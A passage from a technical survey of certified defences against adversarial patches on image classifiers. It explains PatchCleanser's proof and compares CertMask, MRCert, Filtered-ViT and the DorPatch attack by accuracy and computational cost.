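Suppose the classifier labels an unaltered image correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs in which both masks are the same. PatchCleanser then returns the correct label for every version of that image that contains one permitted patch.

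To see why, let x′ be a patched version of an image x, and let M be a mask that covers the whole patch. The two images differ only under M, so they are identical once M is applied to both. Each step can fail in only one way.

The first step could return a wrong label only if all 36 answers agreed on it. The answer under M is y, because x′ with M is the same picture as x with M, so any unanimous answer must be y.

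In the second step, a wrong minority answer passes the test only if the classifier gives it under every second mask. One of these masks is M, which removes the patch and leaves x under a pair of masks. By assumption, the classifier outputs y for that image, so the wrong answer fails the test.

The third step could give a wrong result only if the most common answer were wrong. M's answer, y, would then be in the minority. Since M has already removed the patch, all its second-round answers are also y, so the second step would have returned y. The algorithm therefore reaches the third step only when the most common answer is y.

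The proof works for any classifier and makes no assumption about what the patch looks like or how the attacker made it. To certify a test picture, the designer only has to check the pairs of masks. With 36 masks, this takes 666 classifier calls, 630 for pairs of different masks and 36 for single masks.

### Why the attacker may know the masks

PatchCleanser uses the same masks for every picture, and anyone can compute their positions. Knowing these positions doesn't help an attacker, because every permitted patch position is covered by at least one mask. This differs from the fixed crops and sampling grids described in earlier sections, which attackers can exploit. An attacker who hides evidence outside a crop relies on the classifier never inspecting that area, whereas a patch must stay visible to have any effect.

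The masks don't leave any part of the image permanently hidden from the classifier either. In the example above, at most nine of the 36 masks cover any given pixel, so every pixel is visible in at least 27 of the first-round pictures.

The guarantee applies to the picture that reaches the classifier. Xiang and colleagues resize and crop high-resolution photographs to 224 × 224 pixels before masking them, so the defence does not cover anything outside the crop. The patch size is also measured in the shrunken picture, where 32 pixels correspond to about 154 pixels in a 1080-pixel square taken from a video frame.

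Like the vote over random crops, the guarantee protects small pieces of forbidden material from detection. If an ordinary photograph passes the test with the label "harmless", nothing pasted into a 32 × 32 square can change that label. A moderation service would need a separate check for forbidden material that small.

### Accuracy and running time

Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser with three networks. The best was a vision transformer, which classified 84.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly without the defence.

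| Dataset | Share of the picture in the patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| ImageNet | 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| Imagenette | 2% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 98.7% | 89.1% |

The defence lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet by less than one percentage point because the network still receives most of the picture. Against the 2% patch, its certified accuracy is more than twice PatchGuard's. Certified accuracy is a lower limit because a picture that fails the test may still survive every real attack, though nobody has proved that it will.

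The computation is heavy. An unaltered picture usually needs only the 36 classifier calls of the first round, but a picture can need up to 666 if those calls give different results. Pictures took an average of 0.67 seconds each on a graphics card of the time. Using fewer, larger masks cut the time to 0.08 seconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3% because each mask hid more of the object.

Larger patches also require larger masks. Certified accuracy was 46.1% for a 64-pixel patch and 20.5% for a 112-pixel patch, which fills a quarter of the picture. Clean accuracy stayed above 80% even with the 112-pixel patch. An operator who is unsure of the patch size can therefore assume a large one, and the classifier won't make many more mistakes on ordinary pictures, although fewer pictures will have a guarantee.

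### Traffic signs and training with masks

Double masking works only if the classifier can recognise an object with two pieces missing. ImageNet photographs often show a large object with many recognisable parts, but telling one speed-limit sign from another depends on one or two digits in the middle.

In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested PatchCleanser on German road signs. The patch covered 20 × 20 pixels of a 128 × 128 image, or 2.4% of its area, and each of the 36 masks measured 38 × 38 pixels. With normal training, certified accuracy was 4.8% for a ResNet-50 and 1.7% for a smaller network.

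They traced the problem to the masks in the centre. For the smaller network, a mask at the border caused errors on about 3% of the signs, while each of the four central masks caused errors on 50% to 59%. A sign loses the guarantee if even one of the 666 answers is wrong. None of the 651 speed-limit signs passed the test, since a sign for 30 looks like a sign for 80 when its digits are hidden.

Their remedy changes only the training. Each training picture has two of the defence's own masks on it, and half of the time the program deliberately picks one of them from the central part of the grid. The proof still holds because it applies to any classifier. The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

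| Training | Unaltered, with defence | Certified | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| With masks | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

With normal training, the network was slightly less accurate under attack with PatchCleanser than without a defence. An operator who installed it without checking certified accuracy on their own pictures would have run hundreds of classifier calls and lost accuracy. The attack in the last two columns targeted the undefended network, so one tailored to PatchCleanser might do more damage, but it could not push accuracy on the test pictures below the certified figure.

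Training cannot teach the network to read digits that are completely hidden, just as it cannot help with evidence outside a crop. The gain must come from visible parts of the symbol or from other clues in the picture. If some of those clues are backgrounds that happen to appear with certain signs, the 60% may not hold on other roads. Saxena and colleagues used 2,000 of the 12,630 test pictures and trained each network once.

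Smaller masks would leave more of the symbol visible. By the formula above, an 11 × 11 grid would reduce each mask's width from 38 to 29 pixels, but checking all the pairs would take 7,381 classifier calls instead of 666.

### One round of masking

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that avoids pairs of masks by using only one round of masking. It uses many overlapping masks, placed so that every permitted patch lies completely inside at least k of them. In most of the paper's tests, k is 6. If all the masked pictures get the same label, CertMask returns it. Otherwise it returns the label that appears exactly k times, since the masks that cover the patch should be the ones that give the right answer. If no label appears exactly k times, it returns the most common one.

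For a vision transformer on ImageNet and a 2% patch, they report a clean accuracy of 84.5% and a certified accuracy of 75.5%, about 13 points above PatchCleanser's. However, their proofs cover only the placement of the masks. They don't show that the vote returns the right label, and in some cases it would not.

In this test, the masks measured 48 pixels and the patch 32. An attacker who may change a 32-pixel square can choose to change only the 16-pixel square in its middle, which about 24 masks cover completely instead of 6. If the altered pixels fool the classifier whenever any of them are visible, the right label appears about 24 times and the attacker's label more than 1,100 times. Neither appears exactly 6 times, so CertMask returns the attacker's label.

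The attacker has won with fewer pixels than the rules allow, so the 75.5% is not a certified accuracy in the usual sense and can't fairly be ranked against PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

In this test, PatchCleanser needs less computation than Lyu and colleagues' method, even in its worst case. PatchCleanser uses 36 masks and makes at most 666 calls, while Lyu and colleagues' formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. Their claim about speed is based on scaling, since their method's work grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number.

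### Certifying a picture that may already contain a patch

An operator cannot tell from certified accuracy whether to trust the classifier's answer for a new image, which has no label and may already contain a patch.

The operator could run the test with all pairs of masks, using the classifier's own answer in place of the correct label. Zhou and colleagues prove that this never certifies a picture on which a patch has fooled the classifier, if the picture would have passed the test before the attack. One of the masks covers the patch and brings back the original answer, which differs from the classifier's answer on the attacked picture, so the picture gets no certificate. PatchCleanser may still return the right label, but the operator has no proof of it.

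MRCert, their own method, uses more masks to certify its answers for some of these pictures. It first checks whether any pair of masks changes the classifier's answer. If none does, MRCert returns that answer, and certifies it if no group of three masks changes it either.

If some pair of masks changes the answer, MRCert looks for one mask whose answer stays the same when any two others are added. It returns that answer, and certifies it if adding any three others also leaves it unchanged. If MRCert finds no such mask, it tries to recover a label from pairs of masks, but doesn't certify it.

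The extra masks are necessary because the certificate guarantees that the answer would stay the same if somebody changed any one patch-sized area of the submitted picture. If the picture already contains a patch, restoring the original pixels beneath it is one such change, so the answer must match the answer for the original. Adding a second patch elsewhere is another such change, so the method has to handle two patches at once.

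The table gives results for unaltered ImageNet pictures and a 32-pixel patch, which covers 2% of the picture. PatchCURE, from 2024, is a faster successor to PatchCleanser, and VOT is a defence based on smoothing. The last column gives the share of pictures that are certain to receive a correct certificate even after an attack.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified even after an attack |
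|---|---|---|---|
| VOT | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with patches of this size, which reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero. MRCert returned the right label for 49.0% of them and certified 24.8%. PatchCURE returned the right label for 62.2% and certified none. PatchCURE is therefore the better choice for an operator who only wants the most accurate answers. MRCert suits an operator who can treat certified and uncertified answers differently, for instance by sending the uncertified ones to a person.

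With smaller 16-pixel patches, MRCert certified 44.2% of the attacked pictures. PatchCURE certified 12.8%, all of them pictures on which the attack had failed. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures with MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per picture.

MRCert can certify a wrong answer if the classifier misclassifies the original picture without any attack, because a certificate does not rule out that kind of error.

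### Larger, longer and multiple patches

All these proofs assume a limit on the patch, usually one square of known size. If the attacker exceeds it, knowing the mask positions helps them place a patch that no single mask fully covers. In the example with 64-pixel masks, a patch 33 pixels wide that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 64, one pixel beyond the first mask, and the second mask starts one pixel after the patch does. An exposed strip one pixel wide will rarely fool a network, but the proof no longer applies, and a larger patch leaves a wider strip exposed.

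A patch's shape matters as much as its area, because a long, thin rectangle may contain fewer pixels than the permitted square and still stick out of every mask. Xiang and colleagues solved this by adding masks of other shapes, and showed that six rectangular shapes, from 5 × 224 to 224 × 5 pixels, are enough to cover every rectangle with up to 1% of the picture's area. On 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% for squares to 49.8% for all such rectangles.

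For two patches, the defence must apply masks in pairs, and the proof requires the classifier to give the right answer under every combination of four masks, which is 82,251 combinations for a set of 36. Certified accuracy was 45.8% for two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% for one patch of 2%. Splitting the same area into two patches therefore helps the attacker, even when the defender knows there are two.

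Voting over vertical bands cannot guarantee its result against three 22-pixel patches spaced so that no band touches two of them. Each patch covers about 1% of the picture and touches 40 of the 19-pixel bands, so the three touch 120. The leading class would need a lead of more than 240 votes, and there are only 224.

Khanal and colleagues designed Filtered-ViT to defend against several patches at once. It first applies a filter that replaces each pixel with a weighted median of its surroundings, using windows of three sizes. It then applies derandomised smoothing with a vision transformer. The table compares its robust accuracy with that of Smoothed-ViT, a similar defence without the filter. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the correct class wins the vote by the margin described earlier.

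| Patches on each picture | Filtered-ViT | Smoothed-ViT |
|---|---|---|
| One, 1% of the picture | 53.2% | 43.8% |
| Two, 1% each | 51.9% | 42.5% |
| Three, 1% each | 48.4% | 39.9% |
| Four, 1% each | 46.3% | 31.2% |
| One, 4% | 36.7% | 35.3% |

The filter seems to help most against several small patches, but these figures are not guarantees. The researchers placed all the patches in the corners, which is an easy case for vertical bands. Patches in the same column touch the same bands, and a band that wraps around can touch patches at both the left and right edges. Four 1% patches in the corners touch only 62 bands, compared with 160 if the attacker spreads them out.

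The filter also undermines the original proof. With a seven-pixel window, each filtered pixel depends on neighbours up to three pixels away, so a 32-pixel patch can change an area 38 pixels wide and touch 56 bands instead of 50. The filter can also use an attention map computed from the whole picture, which might let a patch affect distant pixels. Khanal and colleagues did not extend the proof to cover the filter or test an attack designed for it.

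The paper's clean accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. They fall from 85.1% with one 1% patch to 79.8% with four, although unaltered images contain no patches.

### Changes scattered over the picture

*DorPatch* (2024) describes an attack that spreads its changes over the picture in many small pieces instead of one compact patch, so no single mask can remove them all. It optimises the pieces to keep working when part of the picture is covered. If the classifier gives the same wrong answer under all 36 masks, PatchCleanser returns that answer after its first round and skips the second.

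The attack evades PatchCleanser in the paper's tests, and some of PatchCleanser's wrong answers even pass its check with all pairs of masks. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only patches that fit inside one mask. But a classifier certified this way is still vulnerable to stickers, because an attacker who can put one on an object can usually put on several.

The same problem affects certificates for individual pictures. MRCert assumes each submitted picture is either unaltered or contains one patch within the size limit. If scattered changes keep the classifier's answer wrong under every group of three masks, MRCert will certify the wrong answer.
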